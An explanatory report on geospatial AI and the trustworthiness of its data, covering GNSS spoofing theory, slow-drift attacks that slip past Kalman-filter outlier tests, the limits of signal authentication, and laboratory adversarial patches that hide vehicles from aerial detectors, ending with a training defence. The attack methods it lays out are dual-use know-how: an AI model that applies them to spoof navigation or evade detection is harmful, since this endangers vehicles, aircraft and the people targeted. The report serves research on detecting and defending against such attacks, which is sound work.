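# Geospatial AI and its dependence on trustworthy geographic data

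## Geospatial AI and the data it depends on

Geospatial artificial intelligence, or GeoAI, is machine learning that extracts or analyses information tied to places on Earth. It uses geographic data, meaning any data with a location attached, such as satellite and aerial images, maps, terrain heights, navigation signals, the tracks of ships and phones, and records of what stands at an address. Farmers use the results to monitor crops, relief agencies to find flooded streets, and armed forces to pick out targets. Ships, aircraft and self-driving vehicles steer by some of the same data. False data can therefore cause a collision or a strike on the wrong building.

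The name GeoAI dates from about 2017, when the first GeoAI workshop took place at a computing conference, but geographers had been trying the idea for decades. In *A five-year milestone*, Hu, Goodchild and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to 1983, when the geographer Jerome Dobson wrote about "automated geography". Three years later the US National Science Foundation named artificial intelligence as one of five research areas for a planned national centre on geographic information, and in 1997 Stan and Christine Openshaw published a book on the subject.

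Researchers still disagree about what the term covers. *A comprehensive GeoAI review* (Boutayeb, Lahsen-cherif and El Khadimi, 2024) collects three definitions, including one centred on programs that imitate human spatial reasoning and another on very large datasets. The International Cartographic Association's list of definitions includes a 2023 proposal by Scheider and Richter to reserve the term for uses of maps that computers cannot yet master, which would exclude any task once a computer had mastered it. The definition that opens this section is close to the one in Binghamton University's *Map integrity* and is broad enough to cover the systems relevant to this report.

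### What the systems do

Object detection draws a box around each thing of a given kind in an image, such as every warehouse on a waterfront. Land labelling assigns a category to a whole scene or to each pixel, so that a ministry can count its hectares of maize. Change detection compares two dates. Cazares (2026), in *The Emerging Paradigm of Geospatial Foundation Models*, describes a common method: a model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its content, and the software measures the angle between the two lists. For embeddings $a$ and $b$ the similarity is

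$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. A low value flags the spot for a human analyst. It gives no reason for the difference, and snow, a new car park or a doctored picture could all produce one.

A phone estimates its position when it puts a dot on a map. It does this mostly by arithmetic on satellite signals, without machine learning. Machine learning can help where those signals are missing, for instance when a drone matches its camera view against stored satellite images. Systems that choose routes, such as the roads an ambulance should take, often use records of how earlier vehicles moved.

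The newest task is answering questions in ordinary language. An agent here is a language model that breaks a request into steps and calls mapping software to carry them out. *Spatial-Agent* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone asking for the driving time from their hotel to the nearest coffee shop. To answer, the agent needs a road network and a route, though the question mentions neither. If the road network is wrong, the traveller still gets a driving time, with no sign of the error. Google has built a larger such agent on its Gemini model, and *Earth AI* (2025) describes how the agent splits a crisis-response problem among specialized models and combines their results.

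Many of these tools now start from a foundation model, a large general model that users adapt to their own task. Cazares, who works for Google's public-sector arm, gives the example of a hurricane, where labelling enough images to train a damage detector from scratch could take days or weeks, too long for a rescue team. A foundation model needs far fewer new labels because it has already trained on images from all over the world, commonly by filling in hidden patches. *Earth Embeddings* (2026) lists floods, wildfire scars and crops among the things that Prithvi, a well-known family of such models from IBM and NASA, can map after adaptation.

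Some developers now publish the embeddings themselves, ready to use. *Forecasting Earth Surface Change in Embedding Space* (2026) names several global sets, including Google's AlphaEarth Foundations and TESSERA, both at a resolution of 10 metres. Using these sets saves a great deal of computing, but users may never have seen the images they were calculated from, and the embeddings don't include anything built after the last image was taken.

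Other models generate images. In *GeoCore-9B*, Do and Kim (2026) trained one that draws satellite-style images from a text description, or from a latitude and longitude alone. They also adapted it to remove clouds, a legitimate use in which the model fills in ground the satellite did not see. The result becomes a fabricated image if someone shares it as an ordinary photograph.

### Where geographic data come in

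Geographic data enter these systems at three points: as training labels, as stored reference data and as live inputs.

Training labels are the examples from which a model learns what a pier or a maize field looks like. Volunteers supply many of them, but A-Xing Zhu, a contributor to Hu and colleagues' article, points out that they cover some places more than others. A model learns most about the places with the most data and may do badly elsewhere, even if every label is right.

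Stored reference data are the maps, terrain models and site records that a finished system uses. They can be accurate when surveyed but become outdated after years in a database. Live inputs, such as drone video or a satellite signal, come from sensors at the moment of use, and there may be only seconds to check them.

The three points also reinforce one another. May Yuan, another contributor to the same article, complains that much GeoAI research just uses data to create more data. Yuan is criticizing the research's lack of scientific ambition, but the practice can also spread errors. If a model mistakes a row of greenhouses for a warehouse and its output goes into a map, the next system will use the mistake as reference data.

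### From sensor to decision

Maven Smart System, the US military's main platform for AI-assisted targeting, combines drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports 179 data sources for one US command in 2024. Computer-vision models search live video and put a yellow box around each possible target, and people check those labels. The software can then rank the aircraft or other forces that might carry out a strike, and an operator orders it. An image may show a long roof and a parked lorry, but identifying the building as a depot or a clinic often requires site records, which may be out of date.

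An aircraft's chain begins in orbit. A global navigation satellite system, or GNSS, is a constellation of satellites that broadcast precisely timed signals; the American GPS and the European Galileo are two. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and turns the delays into distances. Leaving out noise, the measured distance to satellite $i$ is

$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,b,$$

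where $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $x$ the receiver's, $b$ the error of the receiver's clock and $c$ the speed of light. There are four unknowns (three coordinates and the clock error), so a receiver normally needs four satellites.

Other aircraft systems then use this position. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade body, lists the systems that depend on it: navigation, the warning system that alerts pilots to rising ground, and the broadcasts that show controllers where the aircraft is. A false position can therefore shift the terrain display, trigger a needless "pull up" call or suppress a real one, and show the aircraft in the wrong place on a controller's screen. Because the cockpit displays rely on the same position, comparing them with each other does not give a pilot an independent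 check. IATA tells crews to check against ground radio beacons, inertial instruments and the view outside.

Jamming drowns the satellite signals in radio noise, so the receiver loses its position, and crews usually notice at once. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals that make the receiver compute a false position or time. IATA considers spoofing the greater safety risk because it sometimes gives no warning in the cockpit. The equation above offers no protection by itself, because a consistent set of false delays also has a solution. Ordinary civil GPS signals also lack authentication, a check that data come from the stated source and have not been altered. *GPS Interference*, the record of a 2024 briefing by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, adds that the signals are weak enough to overpower easily.

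Ships navigate by the same satellites and broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). According to *AIS transponders*, from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, AIS is mandatory for all passenger ships, for ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, and for cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards on domestic ones. Eriksson and Jeon explain in *How AIS works and what it does* that the broadcast position comes from sensors on board. A crew whose receiver has picked up counterfeit signals can therefore broadcast a false position without knowing it. Analysts tend to apply machine learning afterwards, running models over AIS tracks to predict arrivals or look for smugglers.

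A self-driving vehicle must determine its position to within a fraction of a lane, but GNSS alone can be off by several metres among tall buildings. Many such vehicles, though not all, therefore carry an HD map, a high-definition map of lanes, road edges and signs that is detailed enough for planning a path. The vehicle takes a rough position from GNSS, compares its camera and laser scanner readings with the features on the map, and calculates the position at which they line up. This position estimate is the vehicle's localization. Planning software uses it to choose a path, and the controls steer along that path with no person checking the map in between.

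Sensor fusion combines the different position estimates into one, weighting each by its expected error. In the simplest version, with estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ and expected errors $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the result is

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}.$$

If GNSS has an expected error of 2 metres and the map match has one of 0.2 metres, the map match gets about 99% of the weight, and a GNSS position that is wrong by 10 metres moves the result by only 10 centimetres. If the false GNSS position also comes with an expected error of 0.2 metres, the two count equally and the result moves by 5 metres, more than the width of a lane. Real systems also discard readings that disagree too sharply with the rest, so this is close to a worst case. In the first example, however, an error in the map would pass almost entirely into the result, because the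 map match gets 99% of the weight.

### How data mislead

Some of the ways in which geographic data mislead need an attacker, and some need only time or carelessness.

- A fabricated image is an overhead picture that somebody made, wholly or partly, with a generative model or by editing, and presents as a real capture. The researchers in Binghamton University's account worked features of Seattle and Beijing into a view of Tacoma, Washington.
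- An altered map contains a change that somebody made in order to deceive, such as a missing road or a higher speed limit.
- A spoofed signal leads a receiver to report the wrong position or time.
- A poisoned training set contains examples that an attacker planted or relabelled, so that the finished model later errs as the attacker wishes. Every live input may be sound when that happens.
- A decoy is a false object in the real world, an inflatable tank for example. The camera works and nobody touches the file, yet the picture misleads.
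- A stale record was right once. Subramanian and Jain (2026), in *Toward Governance-Aware Autonomous GIS*, imagine a flood-relief system that plans routes along non-existent roads because its map layers are out of date.
- Honest mistakes include a mistyped coordinate, a volunteer's wrong label and a position error from a satellite signal that bounced off a building.

Models can also err on good data, and an investigator has to distinguish those errors from the ones bad data causes. Subramanian and Jain cite a 2023 test in which Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, to describe walking routes on marked-up maps. It invented a wrong route in each of about 25 trials. Better maps would not have prevented these errors, though models have improved a great deal since then.

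### Authentic, accurate and current

People use "trusted" to mean at least three things about data, and any one of them can be true when another is false. Data are authentic if they come from the stated source and nobody has altered them since. They are accurate if they match the place as it was on the date they describe, and current if the place has not changed since then in a way that matters to the user.

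| Example | Authentic | Accurate | Current |
|---|---|---|---|
| An untouched ten-year-old satellite image of a field that now holds houses | Yes | Yes | No |
| This week's official map, with a bridge in the wrong place | Yes | No | Yes |
| A position from genuine GNSS signals that bounced off a tower a moment ago | Yes | No | Yes |
| A correct, recent street plan that a stranger issues under the mapping agency's name | No | Yes | Yes |

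A decoy does not fit the table well, because a photograph of an inflatable tank can be an authentic, accurate and current record of what stood in the field. The error is in the label "tank", which a model or an analyst added.

How recent geographic data must be depends on their use. An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres in ten seconds, so a position that old is useless for steering, while a terrain model of the mountains below may remain useful for decades. Provenance, the record of where data came from and how they were changed, helps a user judge whether they are recent enough, especially when it includes the date of the original observation. A digital signature can show that a file is unchanged since its publisher signed it, but not that the data are accurate or current.

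### Kinds of evidence

*Trust in foundation models and GenAI* (2025) says that research on trust in GeoAI lags behind research on bias. Subramanian and Jain use eight cases to illustrate the risks of GeoAI that relies on language models. Only three are documented incidents or findings, and none of those three involved a language model. Most of the others are hypothetical, although the flood-relief scenario draws on the GPT-4V test.

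Theory can establish that some false inputs are impossible to detect from the data a system has, whatever software it runs, but not how often anyone sends them. Laboratory attacks show that a particular model fails under conditions the experimenters chose. They don't show whether the attack would still work with changes in weather, distance or camera. Benchmarks test several detectors on the same real and fabricated images, so their scores are comparable, but a detector that scores well may do worse on pictures from a newer image generator.

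Simulations let researchers repeat dangerous situations safely. Field tests add real radios, roads and vehicles, though usually in small numbers and with permission. Measurements across thousands of flights or voyages can show how common interference is and where it happens, but they seldom show who caused it or why. Case reports trace an accident or a strike back to a false or outdated input. They are the best evidence that the harm is real, but a poor guide to how often it occurs, because investigators focus on cases that ended badly. Trials of safeguards measure how many false inputs are stopped and how many good ones are rejected, but only for the attacks the testers included.

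## Theory: what a system can check about its own inputs

Software cannot detect a false input if its data is identical to that of a true one. Much of the theory is therefore about which false inputs are undetectable in this way, and which extra measurements would expose them. The clearest results are for satellite positioning, where they can be derived with a few lines of geometry.

### From travel times to a position

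*An intuitive approach to the GNSS positioning* (2011), a European Space Agency tutorial, starts with a lighthouse that sounds a signal exactly every ten minutes. A ship hears it 20 seconds late. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so the ship is 6.8 km away, somewhere on a circle around the lighthouse. A second lighthouse gives a second circle that crosses the first at two points, one of which may be on land.

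This works only if the ship's clock agrees with the clocks in the lighthouses. If it is three seconds out, every distance is wrong by about a kilometre. The error is the same for both lighthouses, so it cancels when the navigator subtracts one distance from the other. With a third lighthouse, the navigator can find the position and the clock error together. GNSS receivers do the same in three dimensions, which requires a fourth satellite. Engineers call the measured distance $\rho_i$ a pseudorange because it still includes the clock error.

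A receiver that tracks more than four satellites has more equations than unknowns. It computes the position that fits them best, and the remaining misfit can reveal a fault, such as a clock error that makes one satellite's signal inconsistent with the rest. But a spoofer who generates all the signals can make them consistent, so this check can miss the attack.

Counterfeit GPS signals are possible because the civil signals are open. Each satellite transmits with its own code, a fixed pattern that the receiver uses to identify it. The civil codes are public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver. (Military GPS uses secret codes.) The receiver calculates its position from each message's contents and arrival time. The calculation doesn't include the direction a signal came from, so a transmitter on a nearby hill can produce the same reading as a satellite in orbit if it uses the right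 delay.

### Conditions for a successful forgery

Tippenhauer, Pöpper and colleagues (2011), in *On the Requirements for Successful GPS Spoofing Attacks*, worked out what a spoofer has to get right. Suppose a receiver is really at $x$ and the attacker wants it to report $x'$. For every satellite $i$ that the attacker imitates, the following must hold:

$$\lVert x - a_i \rVert + d_i = \lVert x' - s_i \rVert + c\,b'.$$

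Here $a_i$ is the position of the attacker's transmitter, $d_i$ a deliberate time shift expressed as a distance, $s_i$ the satellite position given in the message, and $b'$ the clock error that the receiver will compute. The left side is what the receiver measures, and the right side is what it would measure if it were at the false position. For a single civil receiver, some value of $d_i$ always satisfies the equation, wherever the transmitter is, so without other information the receiver cannot rule out any false position.

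False signals must also smoothly displace the genuine ones that a receiver is already tracking. In experiments over a cable with one receiver model, Tippenhauer and colleagues found that the false signals needed only slightly more power than the real ones, but timing errors beyond some tens of nanoseconds made the receiver lose its lock. A wrong guess about the victim's location made the reported position jump. A defender can look for both effects, although a tunnel also interrupts reception.

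Using several receivers makes the forgery much harder. If all the false signals come from one antenna, they travel the same path to any given receiver, so the differences between their arrival times are the same at every receiver in range. Those differences determine the position, so all the receivers compute the same point and only their clock errors differ. A cargo ship with one receiver at the bow and another at the stern could detect the attack, because both would report the same spot despite the known distance between them.

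The attacker needs several antennas to preserve the spacing, and each additional receiver restricts where those antennas can be placed. For a given satellite position in the message, the possible locations narrow as follows.

| Receivers in the group | Possible places for the antenna that imitates one satellite |
|---|---|
| 2 | Anywhere on a certain curved surface |
| 3 | Anywhere on a certain curve |
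| 4 | Two points at most |
| 5 or more | One point at most |

In the last row, if the message gives the satellite's true position, the one remaining point is next to the real satellite, about 20,000 km away. This is because moving a rigid group of receivers one kilometre east changes their distances to the satellites exactly as if every satellite had moved one kilometre west.

No ordinary attacker can put a transmitter there, but the result applies only to attacks that preserve the spacing exactly, and real receivers are noisy. In *GNSS-WASP*, Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues (2025) preserved the spacing approximately. They used several coordinated transmitters to shift the reported positions of two receivers that were about 10 metres apart. The distance between the reported positions changed by only 0.97 metres on average, which can pass for ordinary noise.

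A nearby transmitter still leaves a trace in the raw measurements. Radio waves spread out as spheres, and a sphere centred on a satellite is practically flat by the time it reaches a group of drones, whereas one centred 5 km away is noticeably curved. A drone at distance $q$ from the middle of the group, at right angles to the signal's path, receives it late by

$$\frac{q^2}{2d},$$

expressed as a distance, where $d$ is the distance to the transmitter. For $q = 45$ metres and $d = 5$ km that is 20 centimetres. A delay at the transmitter shifts every drone's reading equally, so the attacker can't flatten the curve that way. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax*, simulated a detector based on this effect with 16 drones. In straight flight it caught the attack in 13 to 60% of ten-second windows; during a turn, with receivers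 that measured speed precisely, it caught it in all of them. The spacing check that Tibaldo and colleagues had proposed managed at most 5%. The trace fades with distance, however, and a sufficiently remote transmitter would escape.

Comparing receivers only with one another also has a limit that precision cannot remove. Let $z_i$ and $z_j$ be the positions that two drones report, and add the same false shift $h$ to both:

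$$(z_i + h) - (z_j + h) = z_i - z_j.$$

If spoofing shifts every receiver's position by the same amount, the spacings between receivers don't change, so any check that uses only spacings gives the same result as before. In a simulation study, *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) tested a published detector of this kind on a slow common shift. It raised an alarm in 1.7% of cases, below its 5% false-alarm rate. One reference from outside the satellite system, such as a camera fix on a known landmark, reveals the shift.

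### The outlier test and slow drift

Self-driving vehicles usually have outside references, and most combine them with a Kalman filter, a running version of the weighted average used in sensor fusion. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) found Kalman filters in 14 of 18 papers on fused localization from leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019.

The filter predicts the vehicle's next position from its motion sensors. When a new measurement arrives, it subtracts the prediction to get the innovation $v$. It also keeps two variances (squared expected errors), $P$ for the prediction and $R$ for the measurement. With $S = P + R$, it accepts the measurement if

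$$\frac{v^2}{S} < 3.84,$$

and then moves its estimate by $Kv$, where the gain $K$ equals $P/S$. The threshold comes from statistics: if errors follow a bell curve and the variances are right, an honest measurement exceeds it 5% of the time.

If $P = 0.25$ and $R = 0.75$ square metres, then $S$ is 1, the gain is 0.25, and the filter accepts anything within 1.96 metres of its prediction. It rejects a false position that suddenly jumps by 10 metres, which scores 100, but accepts one that is 1.5 metres ahead, which scores 2.25. Accepting that reading moves the estimate by 0.375 metres. If the false signal stays 1.5 metres ahead of the moving estimate, every reading passes, and after ten updates the estimate has moved 3.75 metres, about the width of a lane. The vehicle steers to correct the apparent error, so if the estimate drifts left, the car moves right.

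Now add lidar, the laser scanner used for map matching, and let it supply one honest correction after each false reading. If $e_n$ is the error after $n$ rounds and $K_L$ the lidar's gain, then

$$e_{n+1} = (1 - K_L)(e_n + 0.375).$$

The error levels off at $0.375\,(1-K_L)/K_L$ metres, when each correction cancels the push before it. This limit is 1.1 metres for a lidar gain $K_L$ of 0.25, but 7.1 metres for a gain of 0.05, as when rain or an old map has made the lidar match unreliable.

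The drift may continue past that point. With $P$ still at 0.25, a lidar gain of 0.05 implies $S = 5$ for the lidar, so the filter accepts a disagreement of up to 4.4 metres. By the eighteenth round, the uncorrupted lidar reading is about 4.5 metres from the corrupted estimate, so the filter rejects the lidar as the outlier and nothing is left to correct the drift.

This example is much simpler than a real vehicle because it has one dimension, fixed gains and no noise, and its attacker always knows the current estimate. It also allows one lidar reading per satellite reading. In the Baidu Apollo system that Shen and colleagues studied, lidar readings arrived five times as often as satellite readings, which gives the correct readings more influence. Most of the drift they attempted on a recorded drive stayed small. But the filter sometimes rejected correct lidar readings when the uncertainty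 in its own estimate or in the lidar was high, and their FusionRipper attack exploits this weakness.

An obvious repair is to judge the innovations together. Honest ones scatter around zero, whereas those in the example all point the same way. A cumulative-sum test keeps a running total,

$$C_n = \max\!\left(0,\; C_{n-1} + \frac{v_n}{\sqrt{S}} - k\right),$$

and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. With $k = 0.5$ and a limit of 5, the drift of the first example adds 1 per update and triggers the alarm at the sixth, when the estimate has moved about 2 metres. An attacker can respond by slowing down. A false signal only 0.4 metres ahead never raises the total above zero, yet without lidar it still moves the estimate by a lane's width in 38 updates. With lidar at a gain of 0.25, the same slow drift would level off at 0.3 metres. The running total and the outside reference therefore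 work best together, since the first catches fast drifts and the second limits slow ones.

Lowering the thresholds increases false alarms. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey, describes a test in which phones' innovations reliably exceeded the alarm level under strong spoofing but also rose when signals were weak or bounced off buildings.

Without an outside reference, there is no limit to the error a slow attacker can introduce. Baweja (2026) makes this argument for clocks in *A Conditional Timing Protection Level*. A timing receiver steers its own oscillator by the satellites, so a false signal that shifts slowly enough drags the oscillator along, and comparing the two does not reveal the error, however large it becomes. In a recording from a 2024 spoofing test in Norway, a receiver's time was wrong by about a millisecond while it reported an accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or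 better, so the error was roughly 20,000 times the reported accuracy. However, because the forgery was imperfect, the satellites' signals disagreed slightly with one another, and comparing them would have raised an alarm some minutes before the takeover was complete.

### When a second source helps

Confidence in an outside reference depends on independence. Suppose two sources are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong at once 0.01% of the time, or once in ten thousand. If the errors have correlation $r$, the probability that both are wrong is

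$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p),$$

with $p = 0.01$. A correlation of just 0.1 raises it to 0.11%, eleven times as much. At a correlation of 1 it is back to 1%, and the second source has added nothing.

Comparing two street maps copied from the same base map can't reveal the mistakes they both copied. If the base map shows a bridge that doesn't exist, both maps will show it too, and software that counts agreeing sources will treat the bridge as well confirmed. The maps' agreement is evidence only about what each publisher surveyed separately.

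Sensor fusion has the same weakness, since the weighted average assumes independent errors. Given two positions, each with an expected error of 1 metre, it computes a combined error of 0.71 metres. If both positions share the same error, the true expected error is still 1 metre. The filter then underestimates its error, so it is more likely to reject an accurate third source that disagrees.

It isn't always obvious which sources share an origin. Lidar and cameras are different instruments, but if the vehicle matches both against one HD map, an error in that map affects both position estimates. In Park and Yoo's second simulation, detection of the false shift fell from 100% to 17% when the outside references had a joint-failure rate of 10%.

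Sources that fail independently in normal use may also fail together under attack. Bad weather over a satellite receiver has little to do with a mislabelled Wi-Fi router, but an attacker can interfere with both, and Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) demonstrated coordinated attacks on satellite and Wi-Fi positioning. Voting among sources helps only while most of them are uncorrupted. With a quarter of the references corrupted, Park and Yoo's method recovered the drones' positions to within 0.31 metres; with half corrupted, the error was 2.27 metres. To judge how much a second source is worth, a user therefore needs to know its provenance, because counting the sources that agree is a poor substitute.

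### Why authentication does not establish truth

A publisher computes a digital signature from a file and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check uses only the file, the signature and the public key, so a signed file can pass even if it describes the ground incorrectly.

If a drone camera digitally signs each picture when it takes it, checking the signature will catch a fabricated image that somebody swaps in later, but a real photograph of an inflatable tank will pass. An analyst needs other evidence to detect the decoy, such as a heat reading or the absence of track marks.

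A replayed satellite signal is a less obvious case. Galileo has authenticated its civil navigation messages since July 2025, as Fernandez Hernandez (2025), in *Galileo OSNMA*, records, but the signatures cover a message's contents and a position depends on its arrival time too. Someone can record genuine signals in one place and rebroadcast them in another. Each signal then picks up the same extra delay, say $D$ when expressed as a distance, and the receiver measures

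$$\rho_i + D = \lVert x - s_i\rVert + c\left(b + \frac{D}{c}\right),$$

where $x$ is now the place of the recording. The delay disappears into the clock error, and the receiver reports the recording's location with every message intact. Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, showed that unaltered messages can produce other false positions as well.

Replayed messages arrive late, so a receiver that already knows the time can reject those delayed too long. The European Commission (2025) lists correct time as a requirement for using Galileo's authentication. The smallest delay a receiver can detect depends on the accuracy of its clock. *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (Narula and Humphreys, 2017) proves that no one-way broadcast can fully prevent undetected delays, because the receiver cannot distinguish an added delay from an error in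 its own clock. Telling them apart requires measuring the round trip, which an ordinary GNSS receiver cannot do because it never transmits.

A signed record can become wrong without an attack. Suppose a land registry signs an entry in 2016 listing a building as a warehouse, and a clinic moves in five years later. The signature remains valid because nobody has changed the file. A signed date shows how old the entry is, but not whether the building's use has changed. An expiry date would force the registry to renew the entry, but if a clerk did so without a fresh inspection, the outdated information would simply be signed again.

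### The missing frequencies

Theory cannot establish how often attacks succeed in practice. Tippenhauer and colleagues deliberately assumed a strong attacker who knows where the victims are. A real attacker may misjudge the distance, lose sight of the target in traffic, or face a crew that checks its position by looking out of the window. But a real receiver may lack checks that the equations make possible, because the manufacturer never installed them or an operator turned them off after too many false alarms.

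The chance that an alarm is real depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a monitor catches every attack and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary trips. If attackers interfere with one trip in 10,000, then 10,000 trips produce one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. If they interfere with one trip in 100, the chance is about half. Only measurements from real traffic can show how often attacks occur on a given route.

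## Laboratory attacks on models that read images and geographic data

A satellite receiver solves a known equation, so theorists can work out in advance which false signals it will accept. The behaviour of a model that reads images depends on millions of numbers learned from examples, so nobody can predict its weaknesses this way and researchers have to look for them by experiment. They usually have a computer alter a picture step by step, keeping the changes that make the model do worse.

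The best-known product of this method is the adversarial patch, a printed or digital pattern that makes an image-reading model miss or misidentify an object. Brown and colleagues introduced it in 2017. In 2019, Thys and colleagues printed a patch that hid people from a detector. In 2022, Du and colleagues put printed patches on and around cars and photographed the cars from above.

### How a patch is optimized

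An object detector proposes many boxes in each image and gives each one an objectness score, its confidence between 0 and 1 that the box contains an object. Users usually keep only the boxes that score at least 0.5. To hide a car, an attacker needs a pattern that pushes the highest score below that threshold.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, a detector from 2018, after training it to find cars in aerial photographs. They assumed an attacker with a full copy of the detector. The computer pastes the patch into a training image, runs the detector and calculates how each pixel of the patch would have to change to lower the score. It then alters the patch slightly and repeats the process with other images. For image $i$, it tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

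$$L_i(P) = \max(\hat{S}_i) + \delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) + \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P).$$

Here $P$ is the patch and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set of objectness scores in the image with the patch in place, so the first term is the score of the most confident detection. NPS, the non-printability score, rises as the patch's colours move away from those a printer can produce. TV, or total variation, adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalizes speckle. The weights $\delta$ and $\gamma$ set how much printability and smoothness count; Woo and Lee used 0.01 and 2.5. Their software also randomly rotated, resized and brightened the patch during the process so that the pattern would not depend on one view.

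The smoothness term affects how well the patches work even before they are printed. Patches around a car cut the detector's scores by an average of 33% with $\gamma$ at zero, about 80% with $\gamma$ between 1 and 2.5, and 47% with $\gamma$ at 40, when the pattern had become almost a single colour. Fine speckle probably helps little because it disappears when the patch shrinks to the few pixels it occupies in an aerial image.

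### From the screen to the car roof

A physical patch has to work after being printed, lit by daylight and photographed from a distance. To measure some of the colour lost in printing, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours. On average, the printed colours were 46% less vivid than the ones they had specified.

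Image resolution removes fine detail. Suppose a square decal is $s$ metres wide, with $R$ coloured cells along each side, and one image pixel covers $g$ metres of ground. The number of cells along the side of each pixel is then

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}.$$

For a 2-metre decal with 256 cells a side and a pixel size of 5.6 cm, $\rho$ is about 7. The camera blends roughly 50 cells into each pixel, and the whole decal is only 36 pixels wide in the image. If the drone climbs, $g$ grows and more of the pattern blurs away. The decal also looks smaller from an angle. At 60 degrees off the vertical, a flat roof looks half as deep as it does from straight above. Sun, shade and glare also change the colours that reach the camera.

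Shrestha and colleagues tested these effects in a simulated city. They optimized decals on seven vehicles and tried them on three others. A decal succeeded if a model that could locate the vehicle without it could not locate the vehicle with it. Against SegFormer-B0, a model that assigns a category to every pixel, one decal succeeded 69% of the time when the camera looked almost straight down from 19 to 30 metres. From 50 to 63 metres, it succeeded 4% of the time. It never succeeded when the view was more than 60 degrees off the vertical.

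Limiting the colours sometimes strengthened the attack. Decals restricted to the measured inks did better than decals with an idealized colour set against three of the six ordinary pixel-labelling models, and average success against one of these, DeepLabv3-R101, rose from 66% to 78%. The restricted decals did worse against two of four object detectors and against a model that takes its categories from a text prompt. The researchers made eleven more decals to find out why, and ruled out both the duller colours and the smaller number of colours as explanations. The particular hues seemed to matter, but the researchers could not establish why. When they imposed all their realism constraints together on a smaller decal, success against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

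Attacks are also much less effective when the attacker does not know which picture the camera will take. In 24 test images, a printable decal tailored to each image defeated SegFormer-B0 every time. A single printable decal designed for all vehicles and viewpoints defeated it in 42% of the same images.

### Printed patches in photographs

Woo and Lee compared a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof with three 3.2-metre strips on the ground around the car. In digital tests, the strips cut the average score by 86% and the roof sheet cut it by 73%. In photographs of printed patches, taken from about 40 metres above a side street, the roof sheet worked better. This is probably because the roof sheet moves with the car, while the strips work only if they are in the right position relative to it.

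They also photographed a car park from a drone at 60 metres. In these images, the average score with a roof sheet was between 21% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the car and the light. A car that normally scores 0.9 would score between 0.19, which the detector would discard, and 0.67, which it would keep. Woo and Lee credit their table of printed results to Du and colleagues' 2022 study, so these measurements may come from that study.

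Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, found printed roof patches about as effective as digital ones, or more so. The average score of a detector not trained on the test street fell from 0.83 to 0.01. After training on 780 images from that street, the score with a printed patch was still only 0.38. But their street scene also came from Du and colleagues, so the two sets of printed results may not be independent.

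Shrestha and colleagues' printed test had a different outcome. They put decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each with and without its decal, scaling down the distances to match a drone's view. In the 21 pairs that corresponded to the heights in their simulation, the detector found the vehicle every time. With no successes in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is

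$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

or 13.3% for 21 trials. The simulated rate for a nearly overhead view was 12.1%, so the printed test does not contradict the simulation. The limit may also be too tight, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position as one trial would raise it to about 35%.

| Attack | Measure | Digital | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee: roof sheet, side street | Fall in average score | 73% | 66 to 80% |
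| Woo and Lee: strips around the car, side street | Fall in average score | 86% | 25 to 57% |
| Wang and colleagues: roof patch, detector not trained on the street | Average score (0.83 without a patch) | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Wang and colleagues: roof patch, detector trained on the street | Average score (0.96 without a patch) | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Shrestha and colleagues: roof decal, RetinaNet detector | Share of vehicles lost | 5% | 0 of 21 |

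The measures differ, so the rows can't be compared directly. Still, the results probably disagree partly because the patches had to work under different conditions. Wang and colleagues' attacker trained the patch on pictures from the same camera that would later film the car, while Shrestha and colleagues' decal had to work on new vehicles and from many heights. A fixed traffic camera is thus a much easier target than a drone whose route the attacker can't predict.

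In Woo and Lee's study, whether adding simulated rain, fog and snow during optimization helps the attacker depends on the measure. They conclude that it does not, because roof sheets prepared that way cut scores by only 54%, compared with 73% for sheets prepared without weather. But the sheets prepared with weather were more effective at lowering average precision, a standard summary of how well a detector finds objects. They reduced it to 4.1%, compared with 6.0% for the others.

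### ARMOR, a training defence

Wang and colleagues designed ARMOR to remove this weakness through training when only a few hundred labelled images are available. They first train the detector normally on images from the site. Next they black out everything outside the labelled boxes and place a patch of random coloured pixels on every car, so the detector has to recognize cars from the parts that remain visible. A detector trained only on these images tends to report cars wherever the picture isn't black, so they mix the original photographs back in for a final round of training.

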